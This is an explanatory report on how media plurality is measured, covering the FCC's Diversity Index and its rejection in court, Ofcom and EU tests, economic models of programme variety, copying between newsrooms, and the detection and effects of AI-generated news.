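The evidence was mixed, and the FCC called it "not conclusive". CanWest, which controlled about 30 per cent of Canada's daily newspaper circulation, made its papers print editorials from headquarters and forbade local editorials to contradict them. But David Pritchard studied ten commonly owned pairs of newspapers and television stations during the 2000 presidential campaign and found that in five of them the newspaper's slant differed noticeably from the station's. He had no comparison group of separately owned outlets, so his study can't show whether common ownership made the other five pairs more alike.

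### The Diversity Index

American law at the time required the FCC to review its ownership rules every two years and drop any that were no longer in the public interest. In 2003 the FCC decided to set narrower limits in place of the newspaper ban and a similar restriction on owning radio and television stations together. To identify where such combinations would do the most harm, it adapted the HHI, with its scale of 0 to 10,000, into a measure it called the Diversity Index.

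The calculation began with a weight for each medium. Nielsen, the audience research company, had surveyed 3,136 households for the FCC and asked which sources they had used for local news and current affairs in the past seven days. The officials left out magazines, which are mostly national, and cable television, because many people seemed to have confused cable channels with broadcast channels they received by cable. The weights based on the remaining answers were 33.8 per cent for broadcast television, 24.9 for radio, 20.2 for daily newspapers, 12.5 for the internet and 8.6 for weekly newspapers.

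These weights depended heavily on the question asked. When Nielsen asked people for their primary source of news, television rose to 57.8 per cent and radio fell to 10.3. The FCC rejected those figures because they combined local and national news, and its concern was local news.

Next, the officials divided each medium's weight equally among its outlets. New York had 23 television stations, so each got 4.3 per cent of television's weight, regardless of its audience. The officials assumed that every market had one independent weekly newspaper. They divided the internet's weight between the telephone and cable companies that connected people to it, treating those companies as if they published the news. The weekly and the internet therefore added the same 183 points to every market's score, about 30 per cent of the total in the largest markets.

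Finally, they added each owner's shares across the media and calculated the HHI from the totals. ABC, for example, owned one television station and four radio stations in New York. Its television share was 4.3 per cent of 33.8, or about 1.45 per cent, and its radio share was 6.7 per cent of 24.9, or about 1.67 per cent. The total was 3.12 per cent, which, when squared, added 9.7 points to New York's score.

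Under the same formula, a merger of two owners with shares of *a* and *b* raises the score by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. A merger between two large owners therefore raises the score much more than one between two small ones. Markets with five television stations had an average score of 911, and a merger of a newspaper with a television station raised it by 223 points to 1,134. American antitrust authorities considered a market highly concentrated if its score was above 1,800.

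The FCC derived its limits from these results. It banned combinations of newspapers, radio and television in markets with three or fewer television stations and allowed them all in markets with nine or more. In markets with four to eight, it banned only the purchase of a newspaper together with two television stations.

### Why the court rejected the index

Campaigners thought the new limits too loose, media companies thought them too strict, and both sued. In *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent the limits back to the FCC. The judges didn't object to using the HHI as a starting point and agreed that the FCC could drop the blanket ban, but they found three faults in how it had used the index.

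The first concerned the internet. The FCC had excluded cable because it offered little independent local news, yet the same was true of the internet in 2003. Most people who got local news online went to the websites of newspapers (62 per cent) or television stations (39 per cent), which largely repeated what those outlets had reported. The officials' examples of independent sites, the Drudge Report and Salon, covered national affairs. Had the FCC excluded the internet too, every other weight would have risen by a seventh, the average score for markets with five television stations would have been about 1,048 instead of 911, and the newspaper and television merger would have added about 291 points instead of 223.

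The second fault was that the index gave outlets equal shares. Dutchess Community College ran a television station in the New York market, and the index gave it 4.3 per cent of television, the same as each of the big networks' stations. After weighting, the college had 1.5 per cent of the whole market, while The New York Times Company, which owned the third-largest newspaper in America and a radio station, had 1.4 per cent. The judges wrote that accepting this would require them "to abandon both logic and reality". The flaw also affected how the index scored mergers. If ABC had bought the college's station, the score would have risen as much as if it had bought a rival network's station.

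The FCC had defended equal shares on three grounds. It wanted to know whether a viewpoint could be blocked from reaching the public, so it looked at which outlets were available, not how popular they were. It also argued that audiences might change and that a station with no news could start a newsroom. Finally, it said that measuring the audience for news would have required officials to decide which programmes were news, which raised constitutional problems. The judges pointed out that the FCC had already used audience behaviour to weight the media against each other, and had avoided the constitutional problem by letting people say where they got their news. They also saw no evidence that stations often changed how much news they carried.

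The third fault was inconsistency. The table shows how many points three kinds of merger would have added in medium-sized markets.

| Television stations in market | Newspaper and one TV station (allowed) | Newspaper, one TV station and half the permitted radio stations (allowed) | Newspaper and two TV stations (banned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 223 | 393 | 376 |
| 6 | 200 | 340 | 357 |
| 7 | 121 | 247 | 242 |
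| 8 | 152 | 314 | 308 |

In three of the four kinds of market, the FCC allowed a merger that did more damage, by its own index, than one it banned. The differences are small, and the order is reversed in markets with six stations, but the FCC had not explained the inconsistency. It had described the index as one of several aids to its judgement and warned that it could not measure diversity in a particular market, but the judges found no other basis for the limits.

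According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC Media Ownership Rules*, the judges traced the faults in the new limits to a single assumption, that outlets of the same type contribute equally. The FCC did not repair the index, and in 2007 it adopted a presumption that some newspaper and broadcast combinations in the 20 largest markets were in the public interest. The litigation continued until 2021, when the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the FCC to repeal its ban on newspaper and broadcast combinations.

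### Counting outlets without their audience or content

The college station's score is absurd because the index measured the wrong thing for its purpose. Counting independent outlets, including tiny ones, makes sense when the question is whether one company can keep a story from the public entirely, because the college station could have broadcast a scandal that everyone else ignored. To find out which voices people usually hear, an assessor needs audience figures. In a town with two television newsrooms, equal audience shares give an effective number of 2, but if one newsroom has 90 per cent of the viewers, the HHI is 0.82 and the effective number is about 1.2.

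Audience figures still don't measure what the outlets publish. Freedman objected that the index would count 26 radio stations as variety even if they all carried much the same material. He also criticised the FCC's worked example, an imaginary "Anytown" with 39 outlets and a score of 738, because it had two daily newspapers and very few American cities did. In Mansfield, Ohio, by contrast, the radio company Clear Channel owned 11 of the 17 radio stations. The formula would have reflected this concentration by adding about 260 points for Clear Channel's radio stations alone, but a reader who saw only the example would think many local markets were healthier than they were.

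An assessor who has only a list of owners can report how many independent companies could publish a story, but not how diverse the news is.

### The British and European tests

British regulators use audience figures. Ofcom, the communications regulator, regularly asks a large sample of people which news sources they use and how often. It combines the answers for television, radio, print and online news to calculate each provider's "share of references", meaning its share of all the uses people report. The BBC's website and television bulletins thus count towards a single total. The Dutchess Community College station would have scored close to zero, because hardly anyone would have named it.

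Ofcom applied the measure when DMGT, which owns the *Daily Mail*, bought the *i* newspaper in 2019. It found that DMGT's share of references would rise from 3.57 to 3.63 per cent, which adds less than half a point on the HHI scale. Ofcom also thought that the *i* would remain a distinct voice within the group, and saw no reason for the competition authority to investigate further on plurality grounds. The share of references describes how much of the audience one owner can reach, while the expectation that the *i* would stay distinct is a judgement about internal diversity. A new owner can later change its mind about keeping a paper distinct.

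Surveys also have weaknesses. People forget what they read, and someone who glances at a headline each morning may report the same use as someone who reads for an hour. Respondents may also credit the wrong company. ITN makes the news programmes for several British broadcasters, so viewers who name different channels may be describing the work of one newsroom. Ofcom has dealt with this by distinguishing companies that present the news from those that supply it, and an assessor should do the same.

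The European Media Freedom Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires member states to assess media mergers that could seriously affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from any competition review. This duty has applied since August 2025. The assessment has no formula, but national authorities must consider the merger's likely effect on public opinion and on the range of media available, including online, as well as the owners' other business interests. They must also consider the safeguards for editorial independence and whether the companies could survive without the merger.

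This list covers more of what matters than a share of references does. The question about survival addresses a dilemma, since blocking a sale may close a newspaper. But the law doesn't rank the considerations, so two careful authorities could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing audience shares alongside its reasons.

Neither test applies unless companies merge. The Media Pluralism Monitor, run by a research centre at the European University Institute in Florence, assesses whole countries whether or not a merger has taken place. Researchers in each country answer a long questionnaire about the law, the media market, political independence and social inclusion. Some questions cover concentration among media companies and others cover digital markets. The centre converts the answers into risk scores, where up to 33 per cent means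 low risk and 67 per cent or more means high risk. A high score means that conditions put pluralism at risk, even if no harm has occurred.

### Where AI assistants fit

All three instruments predate widespread use of AI assistants for news, and none fits them well. British merger law developed around newspapers and broadcasters. Ofcom's *The future of media plurality in the UK* noted how much the news market had changed since Ofcom received its plurality duties in 2003, and Ofcom has repeatedly recommended extending the public interest test for media mergers beyond print newspapers. The government has since moved to include online news publications and magazines, but an AI assistant isn't clearly either. A technology company that bought a British newspaper could face a review because of the newspaper, but a merger of two assistant makers probably would not.

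The European act covers mergers that involve a media company or an online platform giving access to media content. An assistant gives access to media content in the everyday sense, but it may not count as an online platform, because EU law defines one as a service that stores and spreads information its users provide, and an assistant mostly writes its own answers. Whether the act covers an assistant may therefore depend on the service it is attached to. Elsewhere, the act requires media companies that want protection against large platforms removing their content to declare that they don't publish AI-generated material without human review or editorial control.

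The Media Pluralism Monitor can record the market power of technology companies that also own assistants, but its questionnaires are not designed to show which news sources an assistant uses or what it leaves out.

Even if "media company" were redefined, merger tests would still miss an assistant that became a major source of news by attracting users rather than by buying companies. Ofcom's survey could in principle detect this, since respondents can name an assistant as a source, but Ofcom would then have to decide which company to credit as the source. If an assistant summarises a BBC report, the BBC supplied the facts, but the assistant chose the report and wrote the summary. Counting the use for both the BBC and the assistant's owner may be the most accurate solution. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in June that Ofcom's plans for the year included research on trust in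 chatbots. That research may help to show how much influence chatbots' answers have, but it is not a plurality test.

Google and Facebook raised the same problem of classification earlier. *Essential Principles for Contemporary Media and Communications Policymaking* (Picard and Pickard, 2017) left open whether they were media companies but observed that deleting content and blocking users resembled editorial choices. When an assistant writes an answer, it comes even closer to making an editorial choice. Assistants also affect the outlets that regulators do count. The European think tank interface warned that AI summaries can cut the traffic that publishers depend on, and that small outlets funded by advertising are especially vulnerable. Assistants could therefore reduce the number of independent owners without a merger for regulators to review.

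### Rivals that duplicate and monopolists that vary

These tests matter only if the number of owners affects what people can read, watch or hear, and economists have long had a reason to doubt that it does. In a 1952 analysis of radio in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the economist Peter Steiner argued that competing stations might duplicate each other while a monopolist would offer variety.

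Suppose a town has three radio stations and 900 listeners, of whom 700 want to hear only football, 150 only local news and 50 only classical music. Stations with the same kind of programme divide its audience equally, and each tries to attract as many listeners as it can. If all three broadcast football, each gets about 233 listeners. A station that switched to local news would get only 150, so nobody switches, and 200 people have nothing to listen to. A fourth station would also choose football and get 175 listeners. A fifth station would do better with local news, but no station would choose classical music until about the sixteenth.

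Now suppose one company owns all three stations. It gains nothing by broadcasting football on all three, because its stations would only take listeners from each other. With one station for each taste, it reaches all 900 people instead of 700. By topic, the monopolist's town has the more diverse supply, so counting owners would rank the two towns in the wrong order.

The result depends on people listening only to their favourite kind of programme. If the lovers of news and music would accept football when nothing else was on, the monopolist could close two stations, broadcast football on the third and keep every listener. Another American economist, Jack Beebe, showed in 1977 how much the results change once audiences accept second choices. The monopolist's incentive to offer variety also depends on having enough channels and on low costs for extra programmes.

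More importantly for news, Steiner's argument is about types of programme, not viewpoints. The monopolist gains listeners by adding local news, but it has no such clear reason to broadcast an investigation of its own business. Competitors who all cover the same council scandal duplicate each other's topic, but a mayor who persuades one of them to drop the story achieves little because the others still report it. The argument is therefore strong evidence against using the number of owners to measure the diversity of topics, but much weaker evidence against relying on multiple owners to protect the diversity of viewpoints.

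The FCC's figures are consistent with part of Steiner's argument. Television stations owned by a newspaper in the same market broadcast an average of 25.6 hours of local news and public affairs a week, compared with 16.3 for stations owned by a newspaper based elsewhere. The sample was small, and the companies that had kept a newspaper and a station in the same market may have been unusually strong to begin with. Hours also don't measure variety, because an owner can fill more of them by repeating the same news. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the campaign group Media Action Center (2021) included photographs of station groups showing the same news on several of their local stations.

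### Copying between newsrooms

Outlets with separate owners can also publish the same news because their journalists watch each other. Pablo Boczkowski's *News at Work* (2010) describes this in newsrooms in Buenos Aires. At the website of *Clarín*, Argentina's leading newspaper, staff who wrote breaking news followed rival sites, news agencies, radio and television all day, and hurried to match whatever they found. Feature writers on the same site paid much less attention to competitors, so imitation was strongest in the kind of news that matters most to citizens. An earlier study by Boczkowski and Martín de Santos, *When More Media Equals Less News* (2007), found that the front pages of the country's two leading dailies became more alike as online publishing grew.

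The economist Julia Cagé and the computer scientists Nicolas Hervé and Marie-Luce Viaud measured copying on a much larger scale in *The Production of Information in an Online World*. They collected everything published online in 2013 by 86 French news outlets, including newspapers, broadcasters, websites and the agency Agence France-Presse. Software grouped the articles by event, put them in order of publication and searched for passages that had already appeared elsewhere. A quarter of the stories appeared on another outlet's site in under four minutes. In the version circulated in 2017, only 32.6 per cent of the content was original.

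Some of this reuse was legitimate, because agencies sell their reports to be republished. But republishing them narrows the range of sources, as the Western Newspaper Union's ready-printed pages did in the 1940s. The software looked for matching text, so it would have missed stories that journalists had rewritten from a rival's in their own words. Outlets therefore probably depended on other people's reporting more than the software detected.

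Readers partly offset the copying by favouring original content. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud used audience figures and Facebook shares to estimate that original content made up 57.8 per cent of the news people consumed. Outlets that did their own reporting seem to have gained larger audiences for it, which preserves some of the incentive to report. The share of copied material in what outlets publish is therefore a poor estimate of its share in what people read.

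An assessor can correct a count of outlets by tracing each report to its origin. Suppose ten websites with equal audiences each publish one article about the rent cap. Counting by site gives an effective number of 10 sources. But if six of the sites reprinted the same agency report and the other four did their own reporting, the shares by origin are 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. The HHI is then 0.40 and the effective number is 2.5, regardless of how many owners the ten sites have.

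### Baker's case for dispersed ownership

The American law professor C. Edwin Baker accepted that many owners may publish similar things, but argued that ownership still matters. In *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007), he compared control of the media with the right to vote. Nobody would let one man cast ten thousand votes just because his neighbours would have voted the same way. Democracy requires power to be widely shared as well as used well, and the power to shape public opinion is a large part of that power. Similar content isn't necessarily a fault either. If a hundred editors study the rent cap and independently support it, readers have some reason to think it is a good idea, whereas if one owner tells them all to support it, readers learn only what the owner thinks.

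Baker also argued that dispersed ownership limits the damage when somebody abuses power. His main example was Silvio Berlusconi, whose television channels helped him become prime minister of Italy. An owner who has never interfered may do so in the week before an election, and an assessor can't predict this from last year's content analysis. The FCC reasoned similarly in the same order that weakened its ownership rules. It stated that even if a study found no slant in the news, owners would still have potential power, and that sound policy should assume they might use it.

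His third argument was that smaller, independent owners may accept lower profits in return for good journalism, while large companies with shareholders face pressure to cut costs. The evidence for this claim about behaviour is less clear. A small owner may be devoted to its town but unable to afford a reporter to cover the council. The FCC's figures on local news are evidence against the claim, though they cover television stations and not newspapers. An authority that blocks every merger to keep power dispersed could end up with fewer newsrooms.

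The findings about copying also weaken Baker's point about independent agreement among a hundred editors, which holds only for outlets that do some reporting of their own. Editors who reprint an agency report within four minutes have not decided anything independently, so their agreement adds little to what the agency already said. But Baker's argument from shared power still holds, because each of these editors can stop reprinting agency reports tomorrow, which an employee of a single owner may not be able to do.

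By this argument, an assessment needs to record an assistant's owner and its sources separately. Researchers have compared media ownership with assistants' citations across 77 countries. An assistant might cite forty publishers with forty owners in an answer about the rent cap, but a single company would still decide which of the forty to cite, in what order, and whether to drop one next week. If most people in a city got their news from two such assistants, an assessor who followed Baker would record two owners with power over the news, however many sources the assistants cited.

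## Judging machine-written articles

Counting outlets overstates diversity when many of them repeat the same report, and software has made repetition very easy. But software can also produce reports that nobody would otherwise write. An assessor therefore has to check whether a machine-written article contains something readers couldn't already find, such as a fact nobody had reported or a speaker nobody had quoted, because knowing that a machine wrote it isn't enough to judge it.

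### Automated stories that added reports

Automation clearly widened the AP's coverage of company earnings. AP reporters used to cover about 300 earnings announcements by publicly traded companies each quarter. In the second half of 2014, the agency began giving the job to software from Automated Insights, with figures from Zacks Investment Research. White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* puts the new output at more than 3,000 stories a quarter. *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold* gives 3,700, and Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) gives more than 4,000 by late 2015, up from about 400.

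Automation increased the number of companies the AP covered as well as the number of stories it published. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied the companies in the automated stories, with the AP's cooperation, and Nieman Lab reported that 57 per cent of these companies had received no AP coverage before. Trading in the newly covered companies' shares increased, which suggests that investors, or their trading software, used the stories.

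The gain was in the range of subjects. Stories written from a database of company figures add few speakers or viewpoints, and they can make coverage look less diverse on the usual index. Suppose an agency publishes 1,000 stories a quarter on each of nine topics, which gives an effective number of 9. It then adds 3,000 automated earnings stories, all of which a coder files under the economy. That topic now takes up a third of the output, the HHI rises to 0.167 and the effective number falls to 6, although the agency still publishes all the original stories. An assessor can avoid this by scoring the automated stories separately and recording how many of their subjects nobody had covered before.

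Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge, told Talking Biz News that tests had found a fair number of errors, but that errors became rare once the AP and its suppliers had fixed the causes. The AP's Lou Ferrara said that automation had freed 20 per cent of the business staff's time. If the staff spent that time on reporting, the gain from automation was larger than the count of earnings stories suggests.

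### How common machine-written news is

Language models have extended automation well beyond earnings stories. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran the articles through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Pangram labelled 9.1 per cent of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated, and a little over half of those as wholly AI-generated.

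Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones, although the circulation figures were mostly from 2019 and covered only about half the papers. Weather had the highest rate of any topic, at 27.7 per cent, and war and conflict had one of the lowest, at 4.3 per cent. The rate also varied by owner, from under 1 per cent at Hearst to more than 15 per cent at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media.

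Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. They also checked the facts in 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. At least one false or unsupported claim appeared in 41 of the articles labelled AI-generated, compared with five of those labelled human-written. Some of the errors were fabricated quotations, which are a particular problem when measuring diversity because a coder who counts speakers will count an invented one as an extra voice.

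More recent figures are higher but measure different things. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran a newer version of Pangram on 1,000 news articles from November 2026, and it classified 812 as human-written. The remaining 19 per cent is about twice the share in the 2025 audit, but they gathered the articles to test detectors, not to estimate how common AI text is in the press. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, drew a proper sample of 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24 per cent contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Their sample included the websites of businesses such as hairdressers and dog-walking services as well as newspapers.

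None of these figures measures repetition. A machine-written forecast for a county with no reporter may be the only one its residents get, while a machine-written summary of a press release adds nothing. Pangram also flagged 31 per cent of the articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. Russell and colleagues suspected that bilingual outlets were relying on translation software. A translated report doesn't add to the variety of sources, but it may reach people who couldn't read the original, so it can improve exposure without changing the content.

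### What detectors get wrong

A detector can flag an article that a person wrote, or miss one that a machine wrote. Russell and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms by running Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write one. Pangram flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged in the newspaper audit would be false alarms, which hardly affects the total.

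False alarms matter much more when the true share is close to zero. Russell and colleagues reported that AI use in opinion articles at three leading national newspapers rose about 25-fold, from 0.1 per cent in 2022 to 3.4 per cent in 2025. But 0.1 per cent is also the detector's error rate, so the 2022 figure may be entirely error. The same problem affects *Echoes of Automation* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024 and counted one as AI-generated if at least two of three detectors flagged it. The share in local outlets rose tenfold after the release of ChatGPT, but most of the articles flagged before then must have been mistakes or articles written from old-fashioned templates, such as weather forecasts. So the rise in percentage points is a better measure than the multiple.

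Missed AI-generated articles probably distort the total more than false alarms do. When Russell and colleagues checked Pangram against GPTZero, another commercial detector, the two agreed on 98.4 per cent of the articles that Pangram labelled human but on only 78.4 per cent of those it labelled AI-generated. Translating an AI-generated article also tended to hide its origin. Local news can be hard to classify for a different reason. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a synthetic local news text that two small detectors rated as almost certainly human-written, because they associated its many specific names and its narrative style with journalists.

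An assessor who knows both error rates can correct the count:

True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector catches 80 per cent of AI text and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of human text, a flagged share of 9.1 per cent implies a true share of (0.091 − 0.001) ÷ (0.80 − 0.001), or about 11.3 per cent. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated how often the detector wrongly flags human text from pages published before 2022, and how often it misses AI text from texts of known origin. They let the rates differ between languages and kinds of site.

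Detectors have improved since the newspaper audit. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the newer Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human-written documents and caught about 97 per cent of the wholly AI-generated ones. Texts that a person wrote and a model polished are harder to classify. Some test documents counted as AI prose although the model had changed only about 2 per cent of the words, whereas Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. Two surveys can therefore report different shares of AI text for the same newspaper even if neither detector makes a mistake.

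### Uniform style and uniform viewpoint

Ansari and colleagues also concluded that AI makes writing style more uniform, especially in local media. They compared about 600 paragraphs from opinion articles. Human-written paragraphs in local and major outlets differed by 11.7 points on an index of vocabulary, while AI-generated ones differed by 2.0 points.

This is weak evidence even about style. The researchers chose the paragraphs that GPTZero classified most confidently, so the AI paragraphs were the most typical AI writing and were bound to look alike. They also contained 23 or 24 per cent more of each type of word counted (modifiers, function words and nouns) and of punctuation marks. Such an even increase suggests that they were longer, which can also shift an index of vocabulary. One result does bear on diversity, which is that the AI paragraphs named fewer people, nationalities and groups,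 5.3 on average compared with 6.6, although they were apparently longer.

Even a solid finding about style would not show whether viewpoints had become more alike. Suppose two reporters cover the rent cap. One interviews a tenants' association, the other interviews a landlord who plans to sell, and both have the same chatbot write an article from their notes. The articles may share a rhythm and stock phrases, but they give readers opposing accounts.

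Desai and colleagues make a similar distinction between a text's prose and its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say. A person may have the ideas and a model write the prose, or the other way round. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly judged where the ideas came from in about 97 per cent of 860 documents. Only 50 of those documents had AI ideas in human prose, and all of them were fiction, so the result is weak evidence of how well the test would work on columnists who get their arguments from a chatbot. An assessor could use such a test to find articles in which a model chose the argument, but she would still have to code the viewpoints, as for any other article, to learn whether the arguments differ.

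Some developers try to build a range of views into the software. In *AutoJourn*, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2026) demonstrated a system that starts from a discussion on the forum site Reddit. A language model lists reasons for agreeing and disagreeing with a claim, summarises each side, merges the summaries and expands the result into an article. In benchmark tests, its reasons varied more in meaning than those from the other models tested. Ghosh and colleagues did not test the system in a newsroom.

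Such an article about the rent cap might well include objections that a hurried reporter would miss. But the model writes the reasons itself, so an assessor would need to check that somebody in the discussion actually held them. The system can also rewrite sentences it classifies as biased, and a critical assessor might find that it had toned down the anger she wanted the news to convey.

### A hundred sites and five reports

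In April 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, identified 49 sites that seemed to be mostly or entirely AI-generated, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. By March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) had found 3,006, and it estimated that the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month. Its analysts look for sites that contain a substantial amount of AI text, don't clearly disclose it, and present their articles in a way that would lead an ordinary reader to assume people wrote them.

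The total therefore leaves out sites that disclose their use of AI. Some of the increase may also reflect better detection, since NewsGuard at first searched for phrases typical of chatbots and now uses Pangram, followed by a human check. Newspapers can also be run by AI. Russell and colleagues came across one, the *Argonaut*, whose reporters appeared to be invented.

Suppose a hundred such sites with equal audiences each publish one article about the rent cap, rewritten from one of five original reports. Forty use an agency's report, 30 a national newspaper's, 15 a broadcaster's, 10 a local paper's and five a trade magazine's. There are 100 outlets, but when the articles are grouped by original report, the HHI is 0.285 and the effective number of reports is 3.5.

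If another hundred sites rewrote the same reports in the same proportions, the outlet count would double but the effective number would still be 3.5. If one new site sent a reporter to the parliamentary committee and published what a tenant said there, the effective number would rise only to about 3.6, because a single site has a small share of the total. An index that weights reports by how often sites repeat them shows well which reports dominate, but it can hide a valuable new one. The assessor should therefore also give the number of original reports, which would rise from five to six.

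Invented news distorts the calculation in the other direction. In October 2025 an AI-run site called News 24 falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to end its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Nobody had reported the story before, so tracing would identify it as an original unless the assessor removed fabrications before counting. NewsGuard linked 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian operation that imitates local newspapers.

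Tracing reports to their origin has also become harder. Researchers have usually looked for matching text, as the French study of copying did. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, used this method on 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 per cent to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They then made copies of 200 articles. The software detected 92 per cent of the copies they had only trimmed and edited, but none of those that three language models had reworded. It might find no copies among the hundred sites, which would give an effective number of 100.

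Some news organisations reword articles, as AI-run sites do. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) describes news organisations using AI to restructure articles for Google News and to rank higher in search results.

Names are more useful evidence than wording. Metales and colleagues measured what share of the people, places and organisations in an article were missing from a similar earlier article. Unlike a rewrite, an article based on a reporter's own information usually includes new names. Given one rewrite and one independent report of the same event, the test ranked them correctly about 98 or 99 per cent of the time. But it detected only 17 per cent of the ordinary articles that journalists had derived from a shared source, and software can defeat it by inventing details. Assessors still need to check credits, quotations and publication times, and whether each later article adds any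 facts to the earlier one.

She should also be careful about using a language model to weigh the evidence. Metales and colleagues showed four older models false claims about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. One of them, phi4, accepted 21 per cent of the claims after one report and 90 per cent after three identical reprints. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 per cent after three identical reprints and every claim after three differently worded reports of the kind AI rewriting produces. When a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of one agency story, Gemini accepted none of the claims, but phi4 accepted almost as many as before.

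### What journalists find through AI

Software can also narrow or widen an article that a reporter writes herself, because it may select what she reads beforehand. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work in or for news organisations in Germany, China and Malaysia, including editors, producers, technical staff and managers at public, commercial and state-affiliated media, as well as at technology companies.

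Yu and colleagues used the interviews to distinguish four layers between the sources that exist and those that end up in an article. The widest layer contains every source that exists, including local knowledge that nobody has put online and people no journalist has interviewed yet. The next layer contains the sources an AI system can retrieve. A Chinese journalist found that her assistant couldn't locate Arabic material about a foundation in the Middle East, or articles published only on the Chinese platform WeChat.

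The next layer is what the system presents in its answer. A German journalist received opposite answers by wording a question in different ways, each supported by sources from the same outlet. The narrowest layer is what the journalist chooses to use. One interviewee favoured government websites, major news organisations and academic journals, which would leave out most tenants' groups.

Yu and colleagues illustrated the losses with four research tasks, which they gave to GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3 in October 2026. In one, they asked how much groundwater a German factory's permit allowed it to extract, and until when. The German newsroom Correctiv had published the answer on an open web page. Two systems reported that they couldn't find the figures, and Gemini gave wrong ones. All three answered correctly once the researchers supplied the page's address. The source was therefore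 within the second layer but missing from the third. Four tasks are too few to show how often this happens, and the researchers didn't run the same searches on an ordinary search engine, so the results can't show that AI systems miss more sources than older tools did.

The journalists mostly described such failures as problems of accuracy or technique. They checked the facts, improved their instructions or did the research themselves. Those are good habits, but checking the facts in an answer can't reveal a source it left out. When one journalist researched a subject she had written about before, she received only her own earlier coverage.

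An editor at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that journalists fall into routines that are bad for diversity of perspective, such as repeatedly calling the same experts, and she thought AI could widen the choice. A Chinese journalist saw AI as a way to disrupt habitual thinking. These are two people's impressions, and nobody counted the experts they quoted. A newsroom could easily check for this effect by comparing the effective number of experts in its articles from the six months before and after it began using an AI tool.

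That comparison should include more than one newsroom. Suppose ten newsrooms each quote three economists about housing, and no two newsrooms quote the same one, so readers hear from 30 in total. If all ten then ask the same assistant and quote the same five economists it suggests, internal diversity rises from three economists to five in each newsroom, but external diversity, the range across all ten, falls from 30 to five.

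### One report in many versions

Newsrooms can use AI to rewrite an existing report for different readers. The people Yu and colleagues interviewed were mostly willing to let software change an article's form, such as its length and tone, as long as they kept control of its meaning. But they recognised that form and meaning are hard to separate. A radio producer pointed out that saying people "could open" their shops again, rather than that they "opened" them, suggests that something had stopped them.

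Yu and colleagues tested how much of an article's content AI models preserve when they adapt it for different audiences. They took 12 published articles, four each from Germany, Australia and China, and had four models adapt each one for five audiences: young people who get their news from social media, radio listeners aged 65 and over, people still learning the language, residents of a rural area, and specialists. The English and German versions were to be 120 to 180 words long. Half the instructions asked only for an adaptation, and the other half also told the model not to change facts, attributions, degrees of certainty or the balance between positions. This produced 480 versions.

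A researcher, with a journalist's help, had identified two to four pieces of information in each article that a reader needed to understand it, 31 in all. Software then checked which of them each version contained. No version left out so much that the main idea changed, but on average the versions kept only about three-quarters of this information.

They also kept different parts of it. Yu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard distance between two versions, which is the share of their combined facts that appear in only one of them. If an article has four essential facts, and one version keeps the first three and another keeps the last three, two of the four facts appear in only one version, so the distance is 0.5.

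| Model | Kept with basic instruction (%) | Kept when told to preserve meaning (%) | Average distance between versions | Distance if omissions were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.2 | 82.1 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 77.8 | 82.8 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.6 | 79.9 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.4 | 72.2 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The last column shows the expected distance if each version had lost facts at random, at the model's average rate. The real distances are smaller, which suggests that several versions tended to lose some of the same facts. A reader of two versions would therefore recover less of the original than the differences between them might suggest.

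The test counts so few essential facts per article that losing one lowers a version's score by 25 to 50 per cent, and another journalist might have chosen different facts. The researchers set the software's cut-off for counting a fact as present by comparing it with 103 human judgements, then reported its agreement with those same judgements, which makes the agreement look slightly better than it would on new ones. Three of the models were light, cheap ones, and the fourth was more than a year old. The most important limit is that no human editor shortened the same articles to the same length, so the results don't show that software loses more facts than a person would.

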